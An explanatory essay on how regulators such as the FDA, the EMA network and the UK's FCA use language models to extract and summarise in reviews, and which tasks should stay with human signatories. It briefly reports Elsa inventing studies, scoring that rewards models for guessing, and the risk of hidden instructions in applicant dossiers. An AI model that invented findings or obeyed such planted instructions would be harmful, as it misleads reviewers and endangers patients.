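# Human Oversight of AI in Regulatory Review: Extraction, Summarisation and the Limits of Delegation

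## How a regulatory review works and where AI now enters it

Regulatory review is the examination a public authority carries out before it approves or refuses an application or takes some other action on a case. A medicines agency reviews the evidence for a new drug before a company may sell it. Nuclear regulators review the safety case for a reactor, environmental regulators review the likely effects of a mine or a factory, and financial regulators review firms that want permission to handle other people's money. The applicant submits a dossier, the documents and data that support the request. A reviewer, either an official or an outside expert, examines the dossier and writes an assessment. A signatory, the official with legal authority to decide, then approves or refuses the application, often relying on that assessment.

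Dossiers are long, and reading them takes up much of a review. In the last few years regulators have given their staff language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting it from patterns learned in training. Staff use these models to search dossiers, extract facts and summarise the contents. The regulators say that people still make the decisions. How meaningful that assurance is depends on what those people have read and checked themselves.

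### One application, from submission to signature

Suppose a company wants to sell a new gout tablet in the United States. It sends a new drug application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines. The application follows an international format, the Common Technical Document, which has five modules: administrative papers, summaries, the chemistry and manufacture of the tablet, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical studies in people. The clinical module holds a report of each trial and the data behind it, in files that list every dose, laboratory result and adverse event (any harm to a patient's health during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it). An application can run to more than 100,000 pages.

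A project manager logs the submission, and the FDA has 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review. If it is not, the agency refuses to file it and explains why in a letter. Otherwise, a team of a physician, a statistician, a clinical pharmacologist, a toxicologist and chemists reviews it, each responsible for one discipline. For a tablet with an active ingredient new to the American market, the agency aims to act within ten months of the 60-day mark, or within six if the drug has priority.

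Much of the early work is finding information. A physician who wants to know what the tablet does to the liver has to find everything relevant in the laboratory data, the case histories of individual patients and the animal studies in the previous module. The physician may also need the advice that the FDA gave the company years earlier, or the agency's reviews of older drugs of the same type. This stage is the least documented. The written review lists the main documents that the reviewer relied on, but usually not the searches that found nothing.

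The next step is extraction, which means copying specified facts or values from a document into a fixed form so that anyone can check each one against its source. For every trial, the physician fills in a table with the number of patients, the dose, the main result and the number who stopped treatment early, with references to the trial report or the data file. For example, the table might show that 41 of 300 patients stopped early on the tablet, compared with 18 of 300 on placebo. The statistician also reruns the company's main analyses from the data. If any numbers don't match, the team sends the company an information request and adds both the request and the answer to the file.

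Summarisation shortens documents, which requires choosing what to leave out. The physician might write that more patients stopped taking the tablet than the placebo, mainly because of nausea. That sentence can be true and still leave out nine patients who stopped because their liver enzymes rose. Each reviewer summarises for their own discipline, and these summaries become the descriptive part of the written review. The reviewer starts with the summaries in the second module, which were supplied by the company that wants the drug approved.

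Appraisal is the judgement of how good the evidence is, what it shows and whether it is enough. Nine patients with raised liver enzymes may be chance, or they may be the first sign of a drug that will cause liver failure in a few people once a million take it. The data files do not settle which, so the physician considers whether the enzymes fell after the patients stopped taking the drug and whether anything else could explain the rise. The physician also judges whether gout is bad enough, and the existing drugs poor enough, to justify the risk. Each reviewer signs a written review with a recommendation. A team leader records agreement or dissent, and another senior reviewer brings together the findings from each discipline. The agency may also put questions to an advisory committee of outside experts, whose meeting is transcribed and often includes a vote.

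The signatory reads these assessments but usually little of the dossier itself. For a new active ingredient, the signatory is usually the director of an FDA office, and for more routine applications, the director of a division. Directors may overrule their reviewers, as in 2021, when the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab although its statisticians had concluded in writing that the evidence was insufficient. The signatory explains the decision in a memorandum and signs either an approval letter, with the agreed label attached, or a "complete response" letter, which lists the problems that prevent approval. After approving a new active ingredient, the agency publishes the reviews.

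Each stage depends on the earlier ones. The director who relies on the physician's assessment of the gout tablet also relies on the physician's search, table and summary, and a mistake in any of them will reach the signed decision unless someone checks the source.

### What a language model does with a document

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, of which there are billions, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that in fact comes next. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

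P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

The formula has no term for truth. After the words "of the 300 patients on the tablet," a number is very likely to follow. With the trial report in its input, a good model will nearly always copy the right figure, because it learned in training to copy from earlier text. Without the report, it may still produce a figure in the right place and style. A hallucination is a statement by a language model that its source does not support, such as an invented study.

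The way developers grade answers can encourage a model to guess. If a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing scores better on average only when the probability of being right is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A reviewer would want a heavy penalty for wrong answers, but tests that count only correct answers have no such penalty.

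Regulators' tools lower the risk by giving the model documents to work from. The user uploads a file, or a search program finds passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval. The search may still miss the relevant passage or return an old version of a report. The model may attach the right number to the wrong group of patients, or drop a "not". A missed passage is harder to notice than a wrong number, because every sentence in the answer may accurately reflect the passages the search returned.

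### Automation bias: wrong advice and missing warnings

People who use such tools are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, without adequate checking. Psychologists who studied pilots and cockpit automation in the 1990s described two kinds of error that result from it.

An error of commission happens when a person acts on wrong advice. The tool reports that 14 patients stopped taking the gout tablet, but the dossier says 41, and the physician writes 14. An error of omission happens when a person misses something because the tool did not flag it. The tool leaves the nine liver cases out of its list of the trial's safety concerns, and the physician never looks for them.

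A wrong figure and an omission call for different defences. A physician who opens the page cited for the figure of 14 will see the mistake in seconds. The liver cases have no page reference because the tool produced no statement about them. To find them, someone has to read the trial report, or search it by other means, without knowing that there is anything to find. Many regulators and companies promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. This gives the person a chance to correct errors in the output, but helps much less with what the output leaves out.

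### The FDA: Elsa and HALO

The FDA launched its language-model tool, Elsa, in June 2025, after a pilot with its scientific reviewers. The launch came before Commissioner Marty Makary's 30 June deadline for using AI across the agency, and a few months after the agency had cut thousands of jobs. At launch, the FDA described Elsa as an aid to reading, writing and summarising for all employees, from reviewers to investigators. Staff were already using it to speed up the review of clinical protocols (the plans for trials) and to choose targets for inspection. The other uses the agency listed were summarising adverse events, comparing drug labels and writing code for databases of nonclinical data.

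Some of these jobs are riskier than others. A reviewer can check whether Elsa has found the differences between two labels by comparing them side by side. Summarising adverse events, however, requires choosing which harms to mention, and that choice determines whether the summary includes the nine liver cases. Within two months, some employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies.

Version 4.0 followed on 6 May 2026, together with a data platform, HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). The FDA said the new features include document generation, quantitative analysis with charts, web search, dictation, the conversion of scanned pages into searchable text, and better search across large collections of documents. Staff can also build custom agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps with little or no prompting in between. These features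 cover more stages of a review than the 2025 examples did. Document generation can be used for the written assessment, and quantitative analysis for the statistician's work. Converting scans can also affect extraction, because if a digit in an old table is misread, the language model receives the wrong number.

The FDA has also moved Elsa from its original model, Anthropic's Claude, to Google's Gemini, and now hosts the tool on Google's cloud. Two models given the same document and instruction can write different summaries, so an agency that had measured the old model's error rate would need to measure the new one's, even if users noticed little difference.

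HALO matters more for how reviewers work. The FDA used it to merge more than 40 sources of application and submission data from all its centres, and has begun to connect Elsa to the result. Staff can then ask questions about the agency's data without uploading documents to each chat. In May 2026, Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, expected Elsa to become the main way into the agency's systems soon, so the work was not yet finished.

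When the physician reviewing the gout tablet uploads a trial report, they know which document the answer came from, but if they put a question to the whole platform, a search program chooses the documents. The search might turn up a liver warning in the review of an older drug that no one on the team would have thought to open. It could also miss relevant documents, and this stage of the review already leaves the thinnest record. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, a law firm's note for companies that apply to the FDA, likewise treats the connection as more consequential than the new features, and more like infrastructure than a stand-alone productivity tool. It advises applicants to use consistent terms and tighter cross-references, and to make sure that each conclusion traces back to the underlying tables, which would also help human reviewers.

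The lawyers had earlier asked whether Elsa would have to "forget" one company's data before it moved on to a competitor's application. The FDA says Elsa does not train on anything that staff enter or industry submits, so this data does not change the model's internal numbers. But what a search may return is a separate question, which depends on access controls. Sridhar Mantha, the FDA's acting chief information officer, told a conference that HALO keeps its data "compartmentalized and segmented by center" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*). However, competing drug companies mostly deal with the same centre, so separating data by centre would not by itself keep their files apart. The agency may well have finer controls that Mantha did not describe.

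Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to speed up drug approvals, according to Hogan Lovells. The figure is a politician's testimony about his own department, and it counts a reviewer who dictates an email the same as one who has Elsa draft the safety section of an assessment. Readers can learn a good deal from it about how widely the tools have spread, but almost nothing about which stages of a review now depend on them.

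Officials gave more specific examples from outside drug review. Tiffany Branch, who directs the FDA's management office, said that AI had made handling freedom-of-information requests 85% more efficient; the agency gets 12,000 such requests a year. Makary said that AI was helping to pick out low-risk facilities for a pilot of one-day inspections. Steven Musser, an associate commissioner for food, saw no use for it during an inspection, because an inspector would struggle to take in the information on the spot. But Eglovitch also quotes him as saying that AI tools are good at "drawing conclusions that we as humans cannot see". This goes well beyond extraction and summarisation, and a reviewer cannot readily check such conclusions.

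Since November 2026, because of an executive order, the FDA (2026) has used "super intelligence", or SI, on its web pages for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The agency warns that both terms may appear during the transition, so readers looking for its documents need to search for both. A page about "SI tools" may describe Elsa, the same tool the agency previously described as AI.

### The European medicines network

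In the European Union, different institutions assess and approve medicines. When a company seeks approval for a drug across the whole Union, teams from national agencies write the assessment reports. An expert committee at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopts an opinion based on these reports, and the European Commission makes the legal decision. AI tools have to serve assessors in about thirty countries and have been introduced gradually.

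EU regulators have had access to Scientific Explorer, a search tool, since March 2024. At first it covered the EMA's scientific advice, which guides companies on how to design their studies. In 2025 the agency extended it to first-time applications to market human medicines. An assessor with the European file on the gout tablet could use it to find documents showing how colleagues had handled similar questions, but would still read those documents themselves.

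EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), a yearly survey of AI in European medicines regulation, also lists tools from the Swedish Medical Products Agency. The agency offers its counterparts a set of web applications that help assessors navigate product information and identify applicable guidelines. In 2025 it added REGULUS, which uses generative AI to process documents and answer regulatory questions. It also added SCHEMA, which uses chemical similarity to apply safety findings from known substances to new small molecules. SCHEMA is closer to appraisal than document search is, because someone has to judge whether two molecules are alike in the ways that matter for safety.

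National authorities also collected 61 possible uses in workshops and sorted them into drafting and summarising, validation and quality assurance, information retrieval, and other uses. For drafting, summarising and quality assurance, the network plans a shared library of tested prompts, the written instructions that a user gives a language model. With a common prompt, assessors in Lisbon and Helsinki at least request the same information when they ask for a summary. However, any omission in the prompt, such as a missing question about dropouts, is repeated in every country that uses it.

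In the European report, EMA says research on AI tools for regulatory assessment still has gaps in model validation, audit frameworks and the standard a tool must meet before regulators can accept it. The network is thus building tools for drafting and summarising while the methods for proving them fit for assessment are unfinished.

### The UK's Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) decides which firms may offer financial services in the United Kingdom and then supervises them for as long as they trade. Unlike a drug dossier, which arrives once, with later additions, a supervisor's file on a firm grows for years as the firm sends in regular returns and other people send in complaints and tips.

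The FCA is interested in AI largely because of the volume of its work. It regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). The government also wants it to supervise about 60,000 legal, accountancy and company-service businesses for compliance with anti-money-laundering rules. That reform still needs legislation, and the FCA expects to phase it in between late 2028 and 2030.

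In its 2026/27 work programme, the FCA committed to using generative AI to review the documents that firms send in, with a rollout across authorisations and supervision after what it calls successful testing. It is also building its own tool to speed up authorisations, the FCA's counterpart to drug approvals, by identifying the key risks in an application earlier.

Under the FCA's later plans, the software would do more. In June 2026 the chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a technology conference that the FCA was exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it takes in a billion rows of data a day. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) described this as work alongside supervisors' judgement. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported that by October the FCA was talking about becoming an "agentic regulator"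 that would automate more of its supervision and step in sooner when it found a problem.

Rathi discussed the review of individual cases in a speech for the City of London's annual dinner on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), the draft that the FCA posted said agents could review cases, bring together a firm's returns and the intelligence about it, and flag gaps or worrying details for staff. The draft contains no timetable, and the FCA cautioned that the spoken version might differ. At the dinner, Rathi argued that more regulation and legislation "responds too slowly" to the threats now facing markets, as quoted in Lyon's *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns* (2026).

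An AI agent that assembles a case file finds, extracts and summarises the information in one run. Staff who receive the file see the result, but the steps in between leave no record unless the agent logs what it searched and what it discarded.

### What the regulators reserve to people

Each of the three bodies reserves a different role for people. In its announcement of Elsa 4.0, the FDA promises that human experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". At the conference in May, officials called the approach "human in the lead" and said that AI was not currently making regulatory decisions, though they would not rule it out for the future.

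If the promise to verify everything is taken literally, the physician checking a summary of adverse events would have to go through the events themselves, and Elsa would save little time. The agency presumably means a lighter check, such as looking at the sources for the points that seem important or comparing the summary with what an experienced reviewer would expect. Such a check may be good enough for many purposes, but the announcement does not describe it or specify whether the reviewer must record having made it. The promise to verify "inputs" has also become harder to keep since HALO. A reviewer can hardly vouch for passages that a search program chose from 40 merged sources in the way she can for a file she uploaded herself, at least unless Elsa lists the passages and she looks at the list.

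In Europe, individual users are responsible for using language models carefully. In September 2024, the EMA and the heads of the national agencies issued principles asking staff to take care over what they enter into a model, think critically about its output and cross-check it. The committee and the Commission keep their legal responsibility for the formal decisions. Neither sees the exchange between an assessor and a language model, so the safeguard depends heavily on the habits of the assessor and the colleagues who read the draft.

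The FCA reserves decisions and difficult judgements for people. It says its staff will remain "at the heart of decision-making" when the new tool helps with authorisations. According to EconoTimes, in the October draft Rathi left human specialists to judge possible market manipulation by AI systems and risks to the wider financial system. He set a similar standard for firms in June, telling them that when they hand tasks to agents, accountability must remain clear and the systems need the right human oversight.

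Reserving hard judgements for specialists works only if the hard cases reach them. Under Rathi's plan, an agent would go through the file and flag what looks wrong, and staff would use the flags to decide where to look. If the agent misses a gap in a firm's returns, the firm may look like an easy case, and a supervisor with several hundred firms to watch has good reason to move on. This error of omission would occur before any person had made a decision that anyone could review. The FCA could guard against it by having staff also check a share of the unflagged files. It has set no date for the agents, so it can still decide how large that share should be.

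## Deciding which review tasks AI may do

The FDA, the European medicines network and the FCA all promise that people will continue to make the decisions. But reviewing a single drug involves hundreds of small choices, and most of them don't feel like decisions to the person making them. To keep that promise, an agency has to go through the review tasks and decide which ones AI may do.

### Four functions that a machine can take over separately

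Engineers had to decide which tasks to automate in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision and acting on it. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the review of the gout tablet, finding every liver result in the dossier is acquisition. Working out whether patients stopped the tablet more often than they stopped the placebo is analysis. The director chooses between approval and refusal, and the agency acts on that choice when it sends the letter.

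They used a ten-level scale for the degree of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help with the decision. At level 4 it suggests a single option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 the person has only a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. An arrangement with a human in the loop is therefore at level 5, halfway up the scale, which is more automated than the phrase suggests.

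Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to consider first how automation affects its users' workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills, and then how reliable the machine is and what consequences its errors have. This order makes sense for regulators too. A physician who has filled in the dropout table by hand for twenty drugs will often notice when a number looks odd, while one who has only approved finished tables may not. On the whole, the researchers accepted a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information, provided it was reliable, and much less in decisions where a mistake could be disastrous.

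That gives a regulator only a rough starting point. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with an earlier critic that such models may describe behaviour in complex systems poorly, and that their predictions often fail to match what people do in real settings. An agency can use the four functions to break a task into parts, but not to predict how carefully its reviewers will check the result.

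Language models also make the functions harder to separate. A physician who types "summarise the liver findings and suggest what we should ask the company" has asked for acquisition, analysis and a proposed decision in one sentence, and the model returns them in one piece of text. It helps to split such a request into its parts before deciding whether a machine should handle it.

### Four questions to ask of each task

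Whether AI may do a review task depends partly on whether the reviewer can check its output against a source. A reviewer can check a dose copied from a trial report by opening the page. With a list of search results, the reviewer can check every document listed, but no source shows which documents the search missed.

An agency can test whether competent reviewers agree on an answer by giving two of them the same sample, though the raw figures may overstate their agreement. Suppose two physicians each read the same 100 adverse events and mark ten as probably caused by the drug. If only five of the events they mark are the same, they still agree on 90 of the 100. Two people each marking a tenth of the events at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for such chance agreement, is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and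 0 is no better than chance. If experts differ that much, nobody can mark a machine's answer right or wrong as they could with a copied dose.

The agency should also ask whether the task requires weighing harms against benefits. If it does, two people can accept every fact in the dossier and still disagree, so checking against the source cannot resolve the disagreement.

Finally, whether a mistake can be reversed depends on when somebody finds it. A wrong number in a draft takes a minute to correct. If nobody notices it until after the approval is signed, it may already have affected how doctors prescribe the drug, and withdrawing the drug does not undo any harm to patients who took it.

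If a task requires weighing harms against benefits, people do the weighing, though AI may supply material or apply weights that people have set. AI may do a task that involves no such weighing, has a source and would get the same answer from any competent reviewer, as long as someone checks the result. For tasks in between, the AI's output is a draft, and the reviewer also works from the source. Tasks need more checking when mistakes are harder to reverse.

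Grant-makers have arrived at something similar. *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (2026), an article by the policy consultancy Technopolis Group, divides the evaluation of funding applications into layers. Formal eligibility, such as whether the forms arrived by the deadline, is the most rule-based and the best suited to AI. Merit is at the other end, with a grey zone of interpretation in between. The FDA's 60-day check on a new application falls partly in that grey zone. Confirming that the dossier contains a trial report is a factual check, but deciding whether the report is complete enough to review takes some interpretation.

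Applied to nine tasks from drug and device review, the questions give these answers:

| Task | Is there a source to check? | Would reviewers agree? | Does it weigh harm against benefit? | Can a mistake be reversed? | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a dose from a trial report | Yes, the page | Yes | No | Yes, until others rely on it | AI copies; reviewer checks the page |
| Listing differences between two drug labels | Yes, both labels | Yes on the differences, less on which matter | No | Yes | AI lists; reviewer judges which matter |
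| Checking a device file for missing test reports | Yes, the list of requirements | Mostly | No | Yes, the company can send them | AI checks; a person confirms before any refusal |
| Searching for earlier decisions on similar products | Only for what the search found | Partly | No | Usually | AI searches; reviewer also searches another way |
| Summarising adverse events | Only for what the summary includes | Partly | Partly, in choosing which harms to mention | Hard once others rely on it | AI drafts; reviewer also works from the data |
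| Drafting questions to the applicant | Partly, the dossier | On the wording, less on what to ask | Sometimes | Yes, at the cost of time | Reviewer decides what to ask; AI words it |
| Ranking safety signals | Case reports, but no correct order | Often not | Yes | Not the harm done while a signal waits | People set the weights; AI sorts; staff sample the bottom of the list |
| Choosing sites to inspect | Past inspections only | Partly | Yes | Only if someone inspects later | AI proposes; people choose and add some sites at random |
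| Judging whether benefit outweighs risk | No | Often not | Yes | Only in part | A person judges; AI finds evidence and checks references |

### The borderline tasks

Drafting questions to the applicant is clerical work when the physician has already decided what to ask. If the physician has noted that nine patients stopped treatment with raised liver enzymes and wants to know whether they recovered, a language model can turn the note into a polite letter, and the physician can quickly check that it asks the right thing. It is a different task when the model reads the dossier and proposes the questions itself. A bad question wastes some of the company's time, but if the model leaves out the question about the nine patients, the letter will still look complete and nobody may ever ask about them.

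A safety signal is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a harm nobody had linked to it, or more of a known harm than expected. Regulators look for signals in reports from doctors, patients and companies, often by comparing how frequently a reaction appears in reports for one drug and in those for all others. Suppose 12 of 400 reports about the gout tablet mention liver failure, which is 3%, against 0.2% for other drugs, a ratio of 15. If 80 of the 400 mention a mild rash, which is 20%, against 1% for other drugs, the ratio is 20. A list sorted by ratio would put the rash first. To put liver failure first, somebody has to decide how much worse it is than a rash, which is a value judgement even if it is entered as a number in a settings file.

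The same difficulty arises whether or not the sorting uses AI. *Data and AI in medicines regulation* (2026), the HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's workplan for European medicines regulators, schedules new signal-detection tools for approved medicines in the second quarter of 2026, and tools for screening reports of unexpected serious reactions in clinical trials a year later. It lists both under data analytics, separately from its AI projects. A regulator that applied its AI rules only to products labelled as AI might never ask who had set the order of the list.

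Using AI to help choose inspection sites, as FDA staff already do with Elsa, can also hide the model's mistakes, because inspections produce most of the evidence about how well a factory is run. If a model ranks a factory as low-risk and no inspector goes there, the agency gets little evidence that could prove the ranking wrong, and the next ranking will lack that evidence too. Inspecting a few randomly chosen sites is less efficient, but it lets the agency check whether low-ranked sites have problems the model missed.

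### Why appraisal stays with people

Appraisal includes the last row of the table and parts of several others. Regulators have reasons to keep appraisal for themselves even where a language model could write a better assessment than a tired physician, as it may now sometimes be able to do.

Take the values first. Suppose that in a year, among a million patients, the gout tablet would spare 200,000 people an attack of gout and cause 100 cases of liver failure. Let w be the number of people spared an attack whose relief is worth one liver failure. The benefit is greater than the harm if

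200,000 > 100 × w

that is, if w is below 2,000. A model can do this arithmetic and write a fluent argument for any w, but the trial data do not contain one. Reviewers don't agree on w either, and few would write it down. Agencies deal with the disagreement through committees, votes and recorded dissent, so that the value they end up with at least has some public authority behind it.

Reviewers also know things that nobody wrote down. The physician may remember that the company's staff became evasive in a meeting when someone raised the liver data, or may have heard from a colleague about trouble with a similar compound. Similarly, a model's training data may contain nothing about a new drug. This lack of information is the weakest reason for reserving appraisal for people, because it will matter less as agencies record more of what they know and connect more of their records to their tools.

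The argument for limiting delegation that depends least on the quality of the models is that someone has to answer for the result. Patients, companies, legislators and judges can demand reasons from an official and hold that person responsible if the reasons are bad. The law also has its own tests of whether the official who signed a decision really made it. A language model will give reasons when asked, but an explanation written afterwards may not match the computation that led to the recommendation, and nobody can hold the model responsible by calling it before a committee or removing it from office.

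The best argument for letting AI appraise drugs is that people do it inconsistently and slowly, and both harm patients. This is a good reason to use a model as a critic. The physician could write down a judgement first, then ask the model for the strongest evidence against it in the dossier. The argument is less persuasive for handing over the judgement itself, because even if a machine applies the same w to every drug, it is still unclear who chose w.

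Some assessments involve less weighing. A generic drug copies a medicine already on the market, so officials settled most of the balance between benefit and risk when they approved the original. Reviewers mainly have to check whether the copy matches, and published standards cover much of that. According to EMA, medicines regulators from around the world have already shared information about an AI-assisted tool for structured assessment of the quality of generic products. Some reformers would go further and let AI decide low-risk cases outright.

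### When a summary settles the matter

Technopolis Group distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines one. That distinction is hardest to maintain with summaries, because choosing what to include means judging what matters. If a summary of a drug's side effects mentions nausea but omits nine cases of liver problems, a director who reads only the summary is free to refuse approval but has been given no reason to. On this view, an agency that lets AI summarise and reserves appraisal for people has delegated much of the appraisal to AI without noticing.

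The objection is largely right about what summarising involves, but it also applies to people, and regulators have faced the problem for as long as they have had dossiers. The physician, however, knows whose interests the company's own summaries serve and reads them with suspicion. The director can ask the physician whether there was anything worrying in the liver data, and the physician may well remember the nine patients and the reason for leaving them out. Nobody knows in advance which way a model's omissions will bias a summary, though researchers have begun to measure how often they occur.

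A search can bias a decision in the same way. Since March 2026, assessors have been able to use Scientific Explorer, the European search tool, to find public assessment reports on earlier applications. EMA's web page *Artificial intelligence* describes this retrieval of precedents as support for decision-making. If a search returns three approvals of drugs with mild liver problems but misses the one refusal, the assessor will view the gout tablet more favourably.

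Summarising can still be kept separate from appraising if the reviewer has access to the source and asks what the summary left out. Simple arithmetic can reveal some omissions. The trial's data file shows that 41 patients stopped taking the tablet. If the summary gives reasons for only 32 of them, the physician knows to look for the other nine, even before learning anything about their livers. An ordinary program must do the count from the data file, because a model that left the nine patients out of its summary might also leave them out of its total.

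Other omissions can't be found by checking totals, such as an analysis that the company planned but never reported. To catch these, the physician needs to write a list of questions before reading the summary, so that the AI's choice of topics doesn't influence the list. The list might cover deaths, reasons for stopping treatment, laboratory values far outside the normal range and changes to the trial's plan. If the summary doesn't cover one of these topics, the physician checks the dossier.

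Checking a summary against the dossier takes time, which the summary was supposed to save. A link to a 100,000-page dossier does not give a reviewer real access if they have only twenty minutes. The signatory also depends entirely on the reviewer having opened the dossier. It would help if the written assessment recorded which passages began as machine summaries and what the reviewer compared them with. If an agency has already used the saved hours to take on more cases, the summary will in practice determine many decisions, regardless of who signs them.

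### What European regulators tell their staff

EMA's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024) mostly leaves each agency to decide which tasks AI may do. It sets out the European network's principles for staff who use these tools, with twelve recommendations for users and four for organisations. Mulryne, a lawyer who advises on medicines regulation, says it was published on 5 September 2024 and recommends it to companies as a guide to how regulators will approach the technology.

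Staff are to review every output for truth, reliability and fairness, and to check more carefully where a mistake could do more harm. To decide how carefully, they should ask whether the use is "straightforward and low risk or knowledge-based and sensitive". With only these two categories, an assessor could argue that summarising adverse events belongs in either.

The most useful instruction for extraction and summarisation is to tell the model to work only from the files provided and to quote exact sentences, which the user can then find in the document. This protects well against invented findings but not against omissions such as the nine liver cases. EMA also advises asking the model to confirm its own answer. That may catch a slip, but it is a much weaker check than opening the file, because the model may make the same mistake again.

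Reviewers probably pay too little attention to the warning that text copied from a document may contain hidden passages that change how the model behaves. Staff should therefore be careful what they paste and, for raw data, make sure they trust the source. In a regulatory review, the source is a company with a large financial interest in the outcome. A reviewer cannot refuse to read the dossier for that reason, so the agency needs to screen files before they reach the model. EMA suggests tools to screen what staff type for confidential information, but not to screen what applicants send for hidden instructions.

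EMA also advises statisticians to test any code a model writes for them, because code that runs without an error message may still calculate the wrong thing. Staff should report severe errors, such as a meeting summary that turns criticism into support. If a language model wrote most of a text, the user should "consider" disclosing that. Because this is only a recommendation, the person who signs an assessment may never learn which parts a model wrote.

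Under the principles, agencies too are to "consider" setting rules on permitted uses, training and how to monitor risks, and EMA encourages them to share their experience. Two national agencies working on the same application could therefore allow AI to do different tasks without either departing from the principles.

Most staff will probably read the principles in EMA's one-page summary, *4 principles for safe and responsible use of LLMs* (2024). It keeps the advice to cross-check outputs and to restrict the model to the content provided, but reduces the warning about hidden text to a line about copying only from trusted sources. It also omits the instruction to ask for exact sentences. The factsheet is accurate, but an assessor who reads nothing else will miss that instruction, which is the best check in the full document.

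The 2024 principles are still in force, and EMA (2025) based a training campaign for its own staff on them. The network's workplan sets their revision for the third quarter of 2027, one quarter after regulators are due to deploy new AI assistants. The 2024 principles mention AI assistants, and the example they give of an assistant's work is scheduling appointments.

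## What the law asks of the official who signs

EMA's principles are advisory, so a decision is not unlawful merely because an assessor ignored them. There is little law on which software a reviewer may use, and more on what the signatory must have considered before signing. Much of that law predates language models by decades, because ministers and agency heads have always signed decisions on files they had not read in full.

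### Deciding from a summary

In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The agents claimed that he had signed the order after only talking to his staff, without reading the evidence or their arguments. The lower court refused to look into this claim, but the US Supreme Court, in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), told it to do so, because the statute required a "full hearing" and "the one who decides must hear". An examiner could take the evidence and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the Secretary himself had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified his order. The Court did not treat a statement in the order that he had done so as conclusive.

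When the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in the second *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court held the order void for a related reason. The officials who had argued the government's side had also written the findings, and the Secretary adopted them before the agents could see or answer them. But in 1941, the Court said that the Secretary should not have had to testify about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. US courts now usually presume that officials considered what they had to, unless a challenger has strong evidence of bad faith, which makes the duty in *Morgan* hard to enforce.

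A summary can mislead even an official who reads every word of it. An Australian minister had to decide whether to recommend granting land in the Northern Territory to an Aboriginal land trust. The mining company Peko-Wallsend and its partners had found a rich uranium deposit on the claimed land. The company had written to the minister's predecessors about what it stood to lose, but the department's briefing left this out. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986), the High Court of Australia held the decision invalid. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister may rely on a summary, and that staff may leave out insignificant facts. But a minister who relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact the law obliges him to consider has failed to consider it, even if he did not know of it.

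A court can also set aside a decision because the official spent too little time on it. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), Australia's Full Federal Court set aside two visa cancellations because the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on both files, which ran to hundreds of pages. The court inferred that he could not have given them the consideration the law required.

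A later Australian ruling, *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), was more permissive. Joseph McQueen, an American who had been to prison in Australia, lost his visa and asked the immigration minister to restore it. His arguments and supporting material ran to 213 pages, including a handwritten plea and letters from his partner and children. The minister read only a 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons, which he signed as his own. Two courts held that he should have looked at the letters himself. The High Court of Australia disagreed, ruling that he could lawfully read the summary "and nothing more", as long as it was accurate and gave a full account of the essential content. The main judgment found that the reasons were inaccurate in stating that the minister had considered McQueen's documents, but it still upheld the minister's decision.

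That permission has limits. A legislature can require a minister to read particular documents. The High Court of Australia also repeated a warning from *Carrascalao* that a summary may not be enough if an argument loses its force when shortened. If the summary includes advice to look at a document, the minister must at least consider doing so.

English law is stricter than Australian law about what a minister must personally know. Australian judges treat what a department knows as known to its minister, but the English Court of Appeal refused to do so in a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. The judges held that ministers need not know everything on the file, but must themselves know enough to make an informed decision. The court upheld the ban because the detail missing from the briefing, about one expert's opinion, was not important enough to invalidate it.

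### If a machine wrote the summary

No judge in these cases had to consider a summary written by a language model, so what they imply for one is inference.

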